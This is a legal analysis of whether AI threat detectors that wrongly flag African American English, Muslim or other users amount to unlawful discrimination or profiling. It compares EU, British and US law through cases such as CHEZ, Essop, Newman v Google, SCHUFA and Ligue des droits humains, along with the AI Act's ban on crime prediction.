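Figures broken down by language would also be useful in court. Suppose a Black user writes a harmless message in African American English (AAE), a detector mistakes it for a threat, and the company closes her account. Detectors misjudge people of every group, so the mistake is not in itself unlawful discrimination. She has to connect it to a protected ground, a characteristic such as race or religion on which a given law forbids discrimination. In the European Union and Great Britain, she could try to show that the detector makes this mistake far more often about one ethnic group. In the United States, she would usually have to show that the company meant to treat her differently because of her race.

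### Direct and indirect discrimination

The EU's main law on the subject is *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), usually called the Race Equality Directive. It defines direct discrimination as treating someone worse than others in a similar position because of race or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral rule or practice puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule or practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. American lawyers call the two "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact".

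A company that refused to serve anyone who said they were Roma would discriminate directly. It might discriminate indirectly if it applied one threat threshold to everyone but used a detector that misread the dialect of one ethnic group, though it could defend itself by showing that it had good enough reasons. Direct discrimination has almost no such defence, because the directive's exceptions cover only certain job requirements and measures to help disadvantaged groups.

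The leading EU case is about electricity meters. In a mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa, Bulgaria, the electricity company CHEZ put all the meters on pylons, six to seven metres above the ground. In other districts, it put them at 1.7 metres. The company said it was preventing tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocery shop in the district, complained that she couldn't read her meter to check her bills.

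In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained that the practice was direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents. Otherwise, it was still likely to be indirect discrimination, because it affected Roma people in considerably greater proportions, and the company would have to justify it.

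CHEZ treated a whole district as potential thieves, although most residents had done nothing wrong. A threat detector that reacts to a dialect similarly treats the people who speak it as potential threats. But CHEZ's managers chose the districts, while an AI company's staff may not know that their detector reacts to AAE, so indirect discrimination is the more natural claim for an AAE speaker.

Some errors come closer to direct discrimination. For example, the English detectors that the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights built scored "I am Muslim" far higher than "I am Christian". If a service refused a user because of such a score, the name of her religion would be the reason, even if nobody intended it.

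Under British law, a good motive does not excuse direct discrimination. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords ruled against a council that gave free swimming to people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The council wanted to help pensioners, but its criterion depended entirely on sex. By contrast, the word "Muslim" is a much weaker indicator of a writer's religion, since historians and journalists use it too, and African American English (AAE) is also only a weak indicator of race.

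The case is harder when a company learns of the bias and keeps the detector anyway. *CHEZ* covers practices that a company maintains for ethnic reasons, but keeping a biased detector because a better one is expensive doesn't quite fit that description. The company's knowledge of the bias would probably do more to weaken its argument that the detector is necessary than to show that it kept the detector for ethnic reasons.

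### Which companies and grounds the law covers

The directive binds private companies that supply services to the public, such as an AI assistant that anyone can subscribe to. Its application to free accounts is slightly less certain because it does not mention unpaid services, although the Court of Justice has refused to read its scope narrowly. In Great Britain, section 29 of the Equality Act 2010 expressly covers services to the public "for payment or not". It prohibits a provider from discriminating by refusing a service, ending it or offering it on worse terms, so it can apply to both refusals and bans. Section 19 defines indirect discrimination in much the same way as the directive.

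The laws differ more in which grounds they protect. The table compares them with California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, a state law on discrimination by businesses:

| Ground | EU-wide law on private services | Equality Act (Great Britain) | Unruh Act (California) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Religion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nationality | Excluded | Yes, as part of race | Yes, as citizenship |
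| Language | Only through ethnic origin | Only through race | Yes, as "primary language" |
| Political opinion | No | Only some philosophical beliefs | Not listed |

A separate EU directive forbids religious discrimination at work but not in services. A Muslim can therefore rely on EU law if a recruiter's software rejects her for her religion, but not if an AI assistant refuses her harmless question about the Quran. Howard writes in *EU Anti-discrimination Law* that legal scholars often describe such differences as a hierarchy of grounds. A 2008 proposal to extend protection to services stalled because it needed the agreement of every member state. Some countries go further on their own, including Germany, which prohibits religious discrimination in standard consumer contracts.

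*PowerBench* found slightly more refusals when a request involved someone from China or one of its allies. Even if such a difference harmed users, they could not base a claim under the directive on nationality alone, because the directive excludes nationality.

Political opinion has the least protection. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on it, but mainly binds EU institutions and governments. France makes it an offence to refuse someone a service because of their political opinions, and Northern Ireland also protects political opinion. In Great Britain, belief in a political philosophy may be protected as a philosophical belief, but support for a party is not protected by itself. No US federal statute stops private online services from discriminating by political opinion, although the District of Columbia's human rights law protects political affiliation.

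Article 14(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act could fill part of the gap. It requires providers of intermediary services to enforce their content restrictions in a diligent, objective and proportionate way, with due regard for users' fundamental rights. Those rights include protection under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights against discrimination based on religion or political opinion.

An intermediary service transmits or stores what its users provide. Social networks clearly qualify, while a chatbot that writes its own answers may not. Article 14(4) therefore fits a ban over a user's stored messages better than a refusal to answer. "Due regard" is also a weaker duty than a prohibition on discrimination, so a company could comply and still make some unequal mistakes.

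### When a dialect or language stands in for ethnic origin

No EU-wide law bans dialect discrimination as such, so our AAE speaker would have to link her dialect to her ethnic origin. *Jyske Finans A/S v Ligebehandlingsnævnet* (2017) shows how such an argument can fail. A Danish lender asked Ismar Huskic, a Danish citizen born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, for a copy of his passport or residence permit before giving him a car loan. It did not ask his Danish-born partner. The lender said it had to follow rules against money laundering.

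The Court of Justice found neither direct nor indirect ethnic discrimination. It reasoned that country of birth alone does not determine ethnic origin, which depends on several factors, including nationality, religion, language, culture and background. The Court also rejected the argument that the check disadvantaged everyone of non-European origin. It required a disadvantage to a particular ethnic origin, but the check applied to everyone born outside a group of European countries.

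An AI company could use both arguments. Language is only one marker of ethnicity, and a detector that over-flags Arabic affects people of many ethnic origins. If the detector also over-flagged Hindi and Thai, the company could say that it disadvantaged no particular group.

The Court weakened the second argument in December 2025, in a case about a Danish law on reducing public family housing in certain areas. One criterion for choosing the areas was that most residents were "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants". According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-417/23* (2025), a criterion covering several ethnic origins can still be inseparable from ethnicity, and an indirect disadvantage need not be limited to one origin. The Court left it to the Danish court to decide whether the law was discriminatory.

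The ruling may also help users because the Court accepted that an increased risk of losing a lease can count as less favourable treatment. By analogy, a detector that raises the risk of a ban for speakers of a dialect could put them at a disadvantage before it bans any particular speaker. Losing a home is far worse than losing a chatbot account, though, so a court might not extend the reasoning that far.

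EU Law Analysis (2026), a legal blog, describes an emerging tension in the case between objective and social understandings of ethnic origin. The choice between them could matter for dialects because, on a social understanding, it would be relevant that many people hear AAE as Black speech, even if a particular speaker has no Black ancestry.

A claim of indirect discrimination doesn't require a dialect to match an ethnic group exactly. The detector only has to harm far more members of the group than other people. But the user needs evidence about the group, not only the dialect. In Sap and colleagues' study, for example, the gap between Black and white authors was smaller than the gap between the dialects.

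In Europe, the gap by race could be even smaller, because few Black Europeans write in African American English (AAE). A test comparing Black and white users in Paris might find no difference. The user would have a stronger claim if she defined her group as African Americans living in Europe, although a court would then have fewer people to compare.

People can sometimes complain of discrimination against an ethnic group they don't belong to. Nikolova was not Roma, but the Court of Justice held that she could complain because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. A white user who writes in African American English could make the same argument. Great Britain's Equality Act has included a similar rule since January 2024.

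### Who has to prove what

Under the directive, the user must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The company must then prove that it did not discriminate. Countries may allow users to rely on statistics to establish these facts.

The user's main difficulty is that the company has the statistics. She has no general right to see them, but the Court of Justice has told national courts to ensure that a refusal to disclose information does not undermine the law. In the Bulgarian case, CHEZ called the tampering "common knowledge" but produced no evidence of it, and the Court allowed the national court to take that failure into account. An AI company that called its detector fair but withheld its error rates could face a similar problem.

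In Great Britain, the user would not have to explain why the detector makes more mistakes about her group. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants challenged a promotion test that ethnic minority and older candidates failed more often, for reasons nobody could identify. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not need to know the reason. This helps considerably in a challenge to a machine-learning system, because even its developers may not understand its decisions.

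She would still have to show that she suffered the disadvantage herself. If she had written a real threat, the company could argue that she lost her account because of the threat, even if it had also banned many innocent AAE speakers.

Her best evidence would probably combine a matched comparison with a sample of real users. For the comparison, she could submit her message in African American English and in standard English to see whether the detector treats them differently. She would have to repeat this many times because some systems give different answers to the same request. The sample would show how often such mistakes affect her group.

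### How the choice of statistic can decide a case

Even with perfect data, the two sides could describe the same detector very differently. In the two-group example, the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless users in group A and 0.2% in group B:

| Comparison | Group A | Group B | B's rate divided by A's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless users flagged | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2 |
| Harmless users left alone | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.999 |

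The user's lawyer would say that innocent members of B are twice as likely to be accused as innocent members of A, while the company's lawyer would say that the detector treats 99.8% of innocent B members correctly, almost the same share as in A.

The company could support its version with the four-fifths rule, which American agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring tests. The agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. Here, not being flagged is the equivalent of being hired. Harmless users in group B go unflagged at 99.9% of the rate in group A, so the detector easily passes. To fail, it would have to flag more than 20% of B's harmless users, about 200 times the share it flags in A.

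Even very inaccurate filters can pass the rule. The image filter NSFW-T wrongly flagged harmless descriptions in AAE about twice as often as those in standard English. But the rule compares the shares let through, which were 67.6% for AAE and 84.4% for standard English. That ratio is 0.801, so the filter would just pass.

The four-fifths rule does not bind courts in cases about online services, and it is only a rule of thumb even in hiring. Smaller differences can also count if they are both statistically and practically significant. In the example, the detector wrongly flags 1,100 people. If group made no difference, about 110 of them would belong to B, but 200 do, which is about nine standard deviations more than expected. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection, the US Supreme Court treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious.

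European courts use no fixed percentage, but they face the same choice between comparing pass rates and comparing failure rates. *Seymour-Smith* (1999) concerned a British rule that employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. The Court of Justice compared the 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women who met the condition, and suggested that the gap was too small to show indirect discrimination. Comparing failure rates would have made the disparity look larger, because women were 38% more likely than men to fail the condition.

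*CHEZ* is more helpful to users because the Court asked whether a measure disadvantages far more people in the protected group than outside it, and held that the inequality need not be serious or obvious. Comparing the people who are harmed also makes more sense than comparing those who are not when the harm is rare and severe. If a drug killed 0.2% of one group and 0.1% of another, the difference would matter even though almost everyone in both groups survived.

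The company's argument is stronger for refusals. If one more harmless user in 1,000 has to rephrase a question, the disadvantage is real but tiny, and a court could consider that when deciding whether the detector is proportionate.

The company might also argue that its flags are equally reliable for both groups, as the makers of COMPAS did. That argument would fail in the two-group example, where precision is lower for B, but it could hold for groups with different base rates. The user would reply that harmless users in both groups are in a comparable situation, so the relevant measure is the false positive rate.

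### When the company can justify the disadvantage

Once the user has shown a particular disadvantage, the company can try to justify it. In *CHEZ*, the Court of Justice accepted that preventing fraud and protecting people's lives and health were legitimate aims. Preventing violent attacks is surely one too. But the company must also prove that the problem exists and that its measure helps, so an AI company would need evidence that its detector catches real threats.

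It would also have to show that the measure is necessary. The Bulgarian equality commission told the Court that other electricity companies had found different ways to prevent tampering and had moved their meters back down. If a less restrictive method would also have worked for CHEZ, the high meters were not necessary. For an AI company, the alternatives might include a better detector or a reviewer who knows the dialect and reads the message before a ban. Google's policy of asking developers about their purpose before it closes an account makes it harder for other companies to argue that they can't ask first.

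Suppose another detector would reduce the false flags in group B from 200 to 100 and still catch nine of the ten real threats. The company would struggle to justify keeping the old detector unless switching was very expensive. If the new detector caught only seven, the company could argue that missing two more attackers is worse than 100 wrongful bans. A court would have to weigh these harms, and could reasonably ask whether human review would prevent most of the bans without missing the two attackers.

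A necessary measure can still be disproportionate. The Court considered the high meters offensive and stigmatising, and noted that they had affected every resident for almost 25 years, regardless of conduct. It said they did not seem justifiable, but left the final decision to the Bulgarian court. Banning someone as a potential attacker is also stigmatising, but the user and the company may be the only ones who know, and a quick, fair appeal would reduce the harm. A refusal is easier to justify because it does the user so little harm.

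### Why similar claims usually fail in the United States

An American user's most obvious federal claim is under Section 1981, part of a civil rights law from 1866. It gives people of every race the same right to make and enforce contracts, and it binds private companies, but it covers only intentional discrimination. Since *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), the user must also show that she would have been treated differently if she were of another race. If a detector misreads African American English because of poor training data, that does not meet the intent requirement.

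Two lawsuits against YouTube show how difficult this is. In the first, African American and Hispanic creators alleged that YouTube's algorithm restricted their videos but not similar ones by white users. According to Law Street Media's *Court Dismisses YouTube Content Creators’ Race-Based Discrimination Suit*, the federal court in Northern California initially dismissed the Section 1981 claim because the creators had not alleged facts showing intentional discrimination. In *Newman v. Google LLC* (2022), it rejected a revised version for the same reason. It also dismissed their claim under California's Unruh Act, which it called "functionally identical".

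The creators then relied on YouTube's promise to apply its rules "to everyone equally", regardless of a creator's background. In its final ruling, *Newman v. Google LLC* (2023), the court held that this promise was enforceable and that algorithmic race discrimination was plausible in general. But it found the creators' evidence far too weak. They compared 32 of their restricted videos with 58 unrestricted ones, but 26 of the unrestricted videos came from large corporations that the creators counted as white. One creator's make-up tutorial on how to look like Donald Trump joked about the Ku Klux Klan, while the videos it was compared with did not.

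A few comparisons were closer, such as those between boxing videos. But even these did not show how YouTube treated the same users' other videos, so the differences could have been random mistakes. The court pointed out that YouTube's promise not to discriminate by identity was not a promise to make no mistakes. YouTube had also imposed the restrictions before making the promise. Large matched comparisons would avoid most of these weaknesses.

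LGBTQ+ creators got slightly further in *Divino v. Google*. They said YouTube had restricted even videos about harmless subjects such as drinking tea. According to *Court Again Rejects Lawsuit Over YouTube's Allegedly Discriminatory Content Moderation* (Goldman, 2022), the court found their Unruh Act claim of intentional discrimination "very thin" but plausible. Goldman, a law professor, objects that plaintiffs can always find inconsistencies among so many moderation decisions because mistakes are inevitable. This is a good reason to distrust hand-picked examples, but it does not apply to a random sample.

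The Unruh Act claim failed anyway because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provides. The court classed removing, restricting and demonetising videos as publishing decisions. The creators' last claim, for breach of an implied contractual duty, failed in 2023. Goldman (2023) explains in *Court Finally Rejects “Discrimination” Lawsuit Against YouTube* that YouTube added its promise of equal treatment two years after the creators sued.

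Another part of Section 230 protects services that restrict objectionable material in good faith. The Republican National Committee sued Google after Gmail sent many of its fundraising emails to spam. The committee cited a study in which Gmail marked 67.6% of Republican campaign emails as spam, compared with 8.2% of Democratic ones. That gap would fail even the four-fifths rule, because Republican emails reached the inbox at only 35% of the Democratic rate.

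In *Republican National Committee v. Google, Inc* (2023), a federal court nevertheless found that the study did not plausibly show bad faith. The study itself found no reason to suspect deliberate bias, and Outlook and Yahoo leaned the other way. Gmail also adapted faster to what its users did with their emails, which more plausibly explained the difference. The committee had run its own experiment, sending two versions of an email that differed only in the donation link. One version reached inboxes normally while almost all copies of the other went to spam, which was further evidence against political bias. The judge called it a close case. In January 2026, an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit and held that Google was not a common carrier (a business like an airline or taxi service) under California law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Win in RNC’s Spam Email Case Upheld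 by 9th Cir* (2026).

Section 230 may protect AI companies less than it protects YouTube. When an assistant refuses a request, the company's own model writes the refusal, so the user is not complaining about how the company published someone else's words. A ban over a user's messages looks more like *Divino*, but the company never published those messages. The company could still argue that it was restricting violent material in good faith.

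### Other American laws and the retreat from disparate impact

Two parts of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 offer little help. Title II prohibits discrimination by race, colour, religion and national origin in places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres, and courts have generally refused to apply it to websites. Title VI applies to organisations that receive federal funding. Most schools do, so it may cover their use of monitoring software, but it does not apply to a company merely because the company sells a chatbot to the public. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), individuals can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination.

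Federal agencies could still use their own Title VI rules to act against unintentional disparities, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI regulations. The order could not repeal laws passed by Congress, such as the ban on disparate impact in employment. Weaker Title VI enforcement matters more to a student whom school software wrongly flags than to a banned chatbot user, who never had such a federal claim.

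State laws differ in whether they require intent and in which uses of AI they cover. A Texas law in force since January 2026 prohibits developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and specifies that a disparate impact is not enough to prove that intent. An Illinois law that took effect the same day covers AI with discriminatory effects, but only in employment. Colorado passed a broader law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024 and postponed it in 2025. It was written for important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, so an ordinary refusal by a chatbot would not have been covered.

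Users have a better chance in New Jersey. In December 2025, the state's civil rights agency adopted rules that recognise disparate impact under its discrimination law, including in public accommodations. A user would still have to persuade a court that an AI assistant is a public accommodation. Section 230 could also defeat a state claim, as it did in *Divino*.

California's protection of "primary language" could help people who write to an assistant in Arabic or Hindi, if they can prove intent. It is less clear whether AAE would count as a primary language. In a 1979 case from Ann Arbor, Michigan, a federal judge found that a school had failed to help children overcome a language barrier because its teachers did not take their Black English into account. The case concerned a different law, but it shows that a court can treat the dialect as legally relevant.

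### The same banned user in three legal systems

None of these rulings concerns an AI assistant, and it is unclear whether any court has decided such a claim. The outcome for our AAE speaker therefore has to be inferred:

| | European Union | Great Britain | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main law | Race Equality Directive, through national law | Equality Act, sections 19 and 29 | Section 1981 |
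| Must she prove intent? | No | No | Yes |
| How does her dialect count? | As a marker of ethnic origin, or through its effect on an ethnic group | In much the same way | As possible evidence of intentional race discrimination |
| Can the company justify an unintended disparity? | Yes, if the detector is necessary and proportionate | Yes, if it is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim | It does not need to |
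| Likely result | Arguable with good data | Arguable with good data | She probably loses |

She could argue that she did nothing wrong and lost a service she needed because of the way her community speaks. Researchers have warned about this problem since 2019, so the company could have tested for it. Only the company can measure how often its detector misjudges AAE, and a short review by someone who knows the dialect might have saved her account. If a matched test showed that the detector accepted the same message in standard English, the company would struggle to argue that her conduct justified its decision.

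The company could answer that it treats every message by the same standard and doesn't know its users' race. Lives may depend on its detector, and no available system is equally accurate for everyone. Most evidence about AAE comes from older classifiers for offensive language, not from threat detectors, and few of the company's European users write in AAE. The company also lets users appeal. If courts held it liable for every statistical gap between groups, it might flag less and miss an attacker, or stop offering the service to some people.

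In Europe, her case is stronger against a ban than against a refusal, and it depends mostly on whether she has group error rates for that detector. If she does, the company has to prove its claims about lives and costs. Otherwise, she might not even shift the burden of proof. In the United States, the same data would probably not be enough unless the company had promised equal treatment, as YouTube did, or had deliberately used dialect to single out Black users.

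A single user is unlikely to pay for such a case over a chatbot account. In Great Britain, a court that finds unintentional indirect discrimination must also consider other remedies before awarding damages. But the directive requires EU countries to let associations with a legitimate interest bring or support claims, and to have equality bodies that can carry out independent surveys. An equality body could send thousands of matched messages to an assistant, which would give users evidence that the YouTube creators never had.

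## When reporting users to the police is unlawful profiling

Suppose the company had closed the AAE speaker's account and also reported her to the police. She could still complain of discrimination, but she might also accuse the company or the police of profiling. Lawyers use "profiling" in two senses, only one of which implies wrongdoing.

### Two meanings of profiling

In policing, profiling means suspecting people because of the group they belong to rather than what they have done. Article 4(4) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) instead defines it as any automated use of personal data to assess someone's health, reliability, behaviour or similar traits. A detector that scores how dangerous a user seems therefore profiles users under the GDPR even if it treats every group identically, and such profiling is often legal.

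Discriminatory profiling and automated profiling can occur separately or together. An officer who stops a man because he is Black discriminates without using a computer. A bank that blocks a card after a burst of unusual purchases evaluates its customer automatically, but ethnicity may play no part in it. If a detector treated Arabic prayers as a sign of terrorism and the police acted on its flags, both kinds would occur.

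### Racial profiling by the police

The fullest international statement on racial profiling is the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination's *General recommendation No. 36 (2020) on preventing and combating racial profiling*. The committee's 18 independent experts monitor compliance with the UN treaty against racial discrimination. According to Moeckli's *Introductory Note to General Recommendation No. 36 (2020)*, 182 states have ratified the treaty, and the committee's recommendations give them authoritative guidance on it. Courts do not have to follow that guidance.

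The committee defines racial profiling as police "relying, to any degree," on race, colour, descent or national or ethnic origin when they decide whom to investigate or whether someone is involved in crime. Software may combine thousands of signals, but the words "to any degree" mean that the police can't excuse the use of ethnicity by pointing out that it was only one of them.

The European Commission against Racism and Intolerance, a Council of Europe body, adopted a different definition in 2007. It lists language and religion alongside race, which would help an AAE speaker or a Muslim. But it covers only police work with "no objective and reasonable justification", so the police have a defence that the words "to any degree" seem to rule out.

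The Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination also warns about proxies, which are neutral-looking data that indicate ethnicity, such as postcodes in segregated cities. A dialect can also be a proxy. The Committee is also concerned about feedback loops, in which biased policing produces more arrests in one neighbourhood and software trained on arrest records then sends more officers there, who make more arrests. An AI company could create a similar loop if it trained its detector on past referrals that already included too many speakers of one dialect.

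Both definitions apply to the police. A company reviewer who distrusts a user because of her ethnicity may be discriminating, but under these definitions it is racial profiling only if the reviewer is acting for the police.

The European Court of Human Rights showed in 2024 how someone can prove racial profiling without the officer admitting it. *European Court of Human Rights rules against Switzerland in racial profiling case* (Dino, 2024) describes how police stopped Mohamed Shee Wa Baile, a Swiss citizen of African descent, for an identity check at Zurich station on his way to work in 2015. He refused to show his papers, and the authorities fined him. The officer said Wa Baile had seemed suspicious because he looked away. A Zurich court later found the check unlawful but did not decide whether his skin colour had been the reason for it.

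The European Court of Human Rights' *Police failed to observe non-discrimination principle during identity check* (2024) reports that the Court unanimously found three violations. The check was discriminatory, the Swiss courts had not properly examined whether it was, and, according to The Swiss Times' *ECtHR condemns Switzerland for racial profiling* (2024), Wa Baile had no effective remedy.

Switzerland lost partly because the Court shifted the burden of proof. Verfassungsblog's *The ECtHR Advances the Battle against Racial Profiling* (2024) explains that two general facts supported a presumption of discrimination: Switzerland had no adequate rules to prevent racial profiling, and international bodies had reported on the problem. A reported user could try to use published research on biased detectors in the same way.

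Her case would still be harder to win than Wa Baile's. The Zurich officer had little more to go on than his averted gaze, whereas police who receive a referral have a message and a company's statement that it looks dangerous. If the detector selected that message because of her dialect, the police may not see the bias. They would see what looks like evidence about an individual, and could honestly say that they never considered her race.

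### When a score counts as a decision

The GDPR applies to the company itself. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Even then, the person must have safeguards, which for contracts and consent include the right to have a human intervene.

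According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the first judgment on this article concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates people's creditworthiness. A woman known as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about her. She asked for the data behind it. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the details secret. It argued that only the lenders made decisions.

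The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) disagreed. A low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so calculating it was already a decision under Article 22. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

A referral involves a similar chain, from the detector to the reviewer to the police. If reviewers forwarded almost every flag without really reading it, a user could argue that the detector's score was the decision. However, the CJEU's answer addressed credit scores and contracts, and no ruling seems to have extended it to reports to the police.

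The Article 22 argument fails if human review is genuine, because the article covers only solely automated decisions. In the two-group example, the reviewers rejected about nine flags out of ten, so the referrals were not solely automated. Innocent members of group B were still five times as likely to be referred as innocent members of group A, but Article 22 does not protect against human reviewers who misread one group more often than another.

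Article 9 of the GDPR bars companies from processing sensitive data, such as data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. It does not list nationality. The exceptions include explicit consent and laws that serve a substantial public interest. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the Court of Justice held that data can be sensitive even if it reveals sensitive traits only indirectly. That could include a dialect, if the company uses it to infer ethnicity. It is less clear whether Article 9 covers a detector that reacts to a dialect without anyone inferring anything from it.

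Article 10 of the GDPR allows companies to process data about criminal convictions and offences only under official control or where a law with suitable safeguards permits it. British law expressly includes alleged offences. It is unsettled whether the EU's version covers a company's suspicion that someone will commit a crime.

The company also needs a legal basis for the referral. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that a private company cannot in principle treat helping the police fight crime as its own legitimate interest. In 2024, the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, which runs a facial recognition database, more than €30 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that Clearview had pointed to the interests of overworked police forces, but the authority did not accept crime-fighting as a legitimate interest of third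 parties.

Referrals can still be lawful. Recital 50, an introductory passage of the GDPR, treats reporting a possible crime or threat to public security in an individual case as a legitimate interest. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities if they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is unclear whether an AI assistant is a hosting service. If it is, the company must report a credible threat from an EU user, although the Act does not require it to search for threats.

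### Passenger screening, the closest precedent

No court seems to have ruled on a threat detector in an AI assistant. The closest case is the CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), about a system that screens air passengers for signs of terrorism and serious crime. A Belgian human rights group challenged Belgium's law and the EU directive it implemented.

Airlines send each country's passenger information unit the booking data of everyone who flies into or out of the EU, including itineraries, contact details, payment and baggage information. Software compares the data with police databases and with criteria set in advance. An official reviews each match and decides whether to pass it on to the police or another authority. An AI company's system has the same stages, in which a detector scans everyone, a person reviews the flags, and the police receive the cases that the reviewer passes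 on.

In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers rejected at least five out of every six people the software had flagged. Its precision was therefore at most 17%, about half of what the Kansas school district found for Gaggle. It may have been lower still, because the people reviewers did not reject were not necessarily criminals. Precision does not measure how likely an innocent passenger was to be flagged, or whether that risk differed between groups.

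One could reasonably call a test with so many false alarms unsuitable. The CJEU accepted that the errors limited the system's usefulness but pointed out that the system had identified some dangerous passengers. It said the system's suitability depended essentially on the human review working properly. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, regretted in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) that the Court had upheld the directive.

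The Court upheld the directive only by reading strict limits into it. Countries may use the system against terrorism and serious crime connected to air travel, but not against ordinary crime. They may screen everyone on flights from outside the EU, since leaving out some groups would let dangerous people avoid the checks. But they may screen all flights within the EU only while they face a genuine terrorist threat. Otherwise, they must limit screening to particular routes or airports where specific indications justify it.

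The ruling on machine learning matters most to AI companies. The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, and the Court concluded that this rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the criteria's weights, without human intervention or review. It added that such systems are so opaque that nobody may be able to explain why a passenger was flagged. The reviewer would then have nothing to check, and the passenger would struggle to show in court that the result was discriminatory.

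The scope of this bar is uncertain. Many detectors learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed until their developers release a new version. A government could argue that it may use these detectors because they do not rewrite their own criteria. But the Court's concern about opacity also applies to fixed neural networks, because developers often cannot say why a network flagged a particular message.

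The criteria also may never be based on race or ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health or several other characteristics. The CJEU held that this ban covers indirect discrimination as well, and did not mention a justification defence like the one in the Race Equality Directive.

Officials may instead consider how people behave while preparing for a trip and travelling, if experience links that behaviour to terrorism or serious crime. The criteria must include signs of innocence as well as guilt, and officials must review the criteria regularly to reduce false positives. In a chat, a sign of innocence might be that the user has spent months drafting a crime novel.

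The human reviewers need their own clear, objective criteria for recognising false positives and detecting discrimination. They must document their work, and they may not forward a case if they lack grounds for reasonable suspicion or have reason to believe that the system produced a discriminatory result. If a reviewer disagrees with the software's result, the police must give preference to the reviewer's assessment.

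A passenger harmed by a decision must be able to understand how the criteria and the software work, though the authorities need not reveal the criteria at that stage. A court reviewing the decision must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria. OpenAI's users have no comparable guarantee, so a user the company reports by mistake may never learn what triggered the report.

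These rules don't bind AI companies directly, because they come from the CJEU's interpretation of a directive addressed to governments. They would matter much more if an EU law required AI companies to scan chats and report threats. The CJEU reaffirmed that giving personal data to a public authority interferes with fundamental rights, however the authority uses the data. A scanning law would therefore have to be necessary and proportionate, and a court would probably base the required safeguards on the rules for passenger screening.

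### Police who did not check for bias

The 2020 British case *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* shows that police can break the law even if no one proves that their software is biased. South Wales Police used cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner whose face the cameras had probably scanned twice, challenged the practice.

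The Court of Appeal ruled for him on three grounds. The rules gave officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force's data protection assessment was deficient. The force had also breached its duty under the Equality Act to consider how its policies affect equality, because it had never tried to find out whether the software made more mistakes about women or ethnic minorities. The judges understood why the manufacturer had kept details of the training data secret for commercial reasons, but said this did not release the police from their own duty.

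The police also argued that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The Court did not consider this enough to meet the equality duty, and pointed out that people also make mistakes in identification. AI companies that rely on human review would probably make the same argument as the police.

The duty applies to public authorities and others who carry out public functions. That includes a police force that receives referrals, but probably not OpenAI. The force can hardly delay its response to a single urgent report while it audits the company's detector. But if it agreed to receive reports regularly, *Bridges* suggests that it should at least ask about the detector's error rates for different groups. However, *Bridges* concerned software that South Wales Police chose and operated themselves, and no court has said whether the duty extends to software that someone else runs.

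### The EU's ban on predicting crime from profiles

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act bans certain predictions of crime. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

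The ban covers AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or on assessing personality traits and characteristics. The Act's examples include nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car. The ban is meant to ensure that authorities judge people on their own behaviour rather than that of similar people.

The ban covers only predictions based "solely" on profiling, but a developer can't avoid it by adding a token extra factor. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* requires any other element to be "real, substantial and meaningful". A system that predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, car and marital status would normally be illegal. So would one that marks children as future offenders because a sibling or friend has a high score.

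The ban does not apply to AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. One of the European Commission's examples is a police investigation of two people suspected of planning an armed robbery, partly because of their conversations in dark web chat groups about buying weapons. What someone has written can therefore count as an objective fact, though it is much easier to verify that they wrote it than that they meant it.

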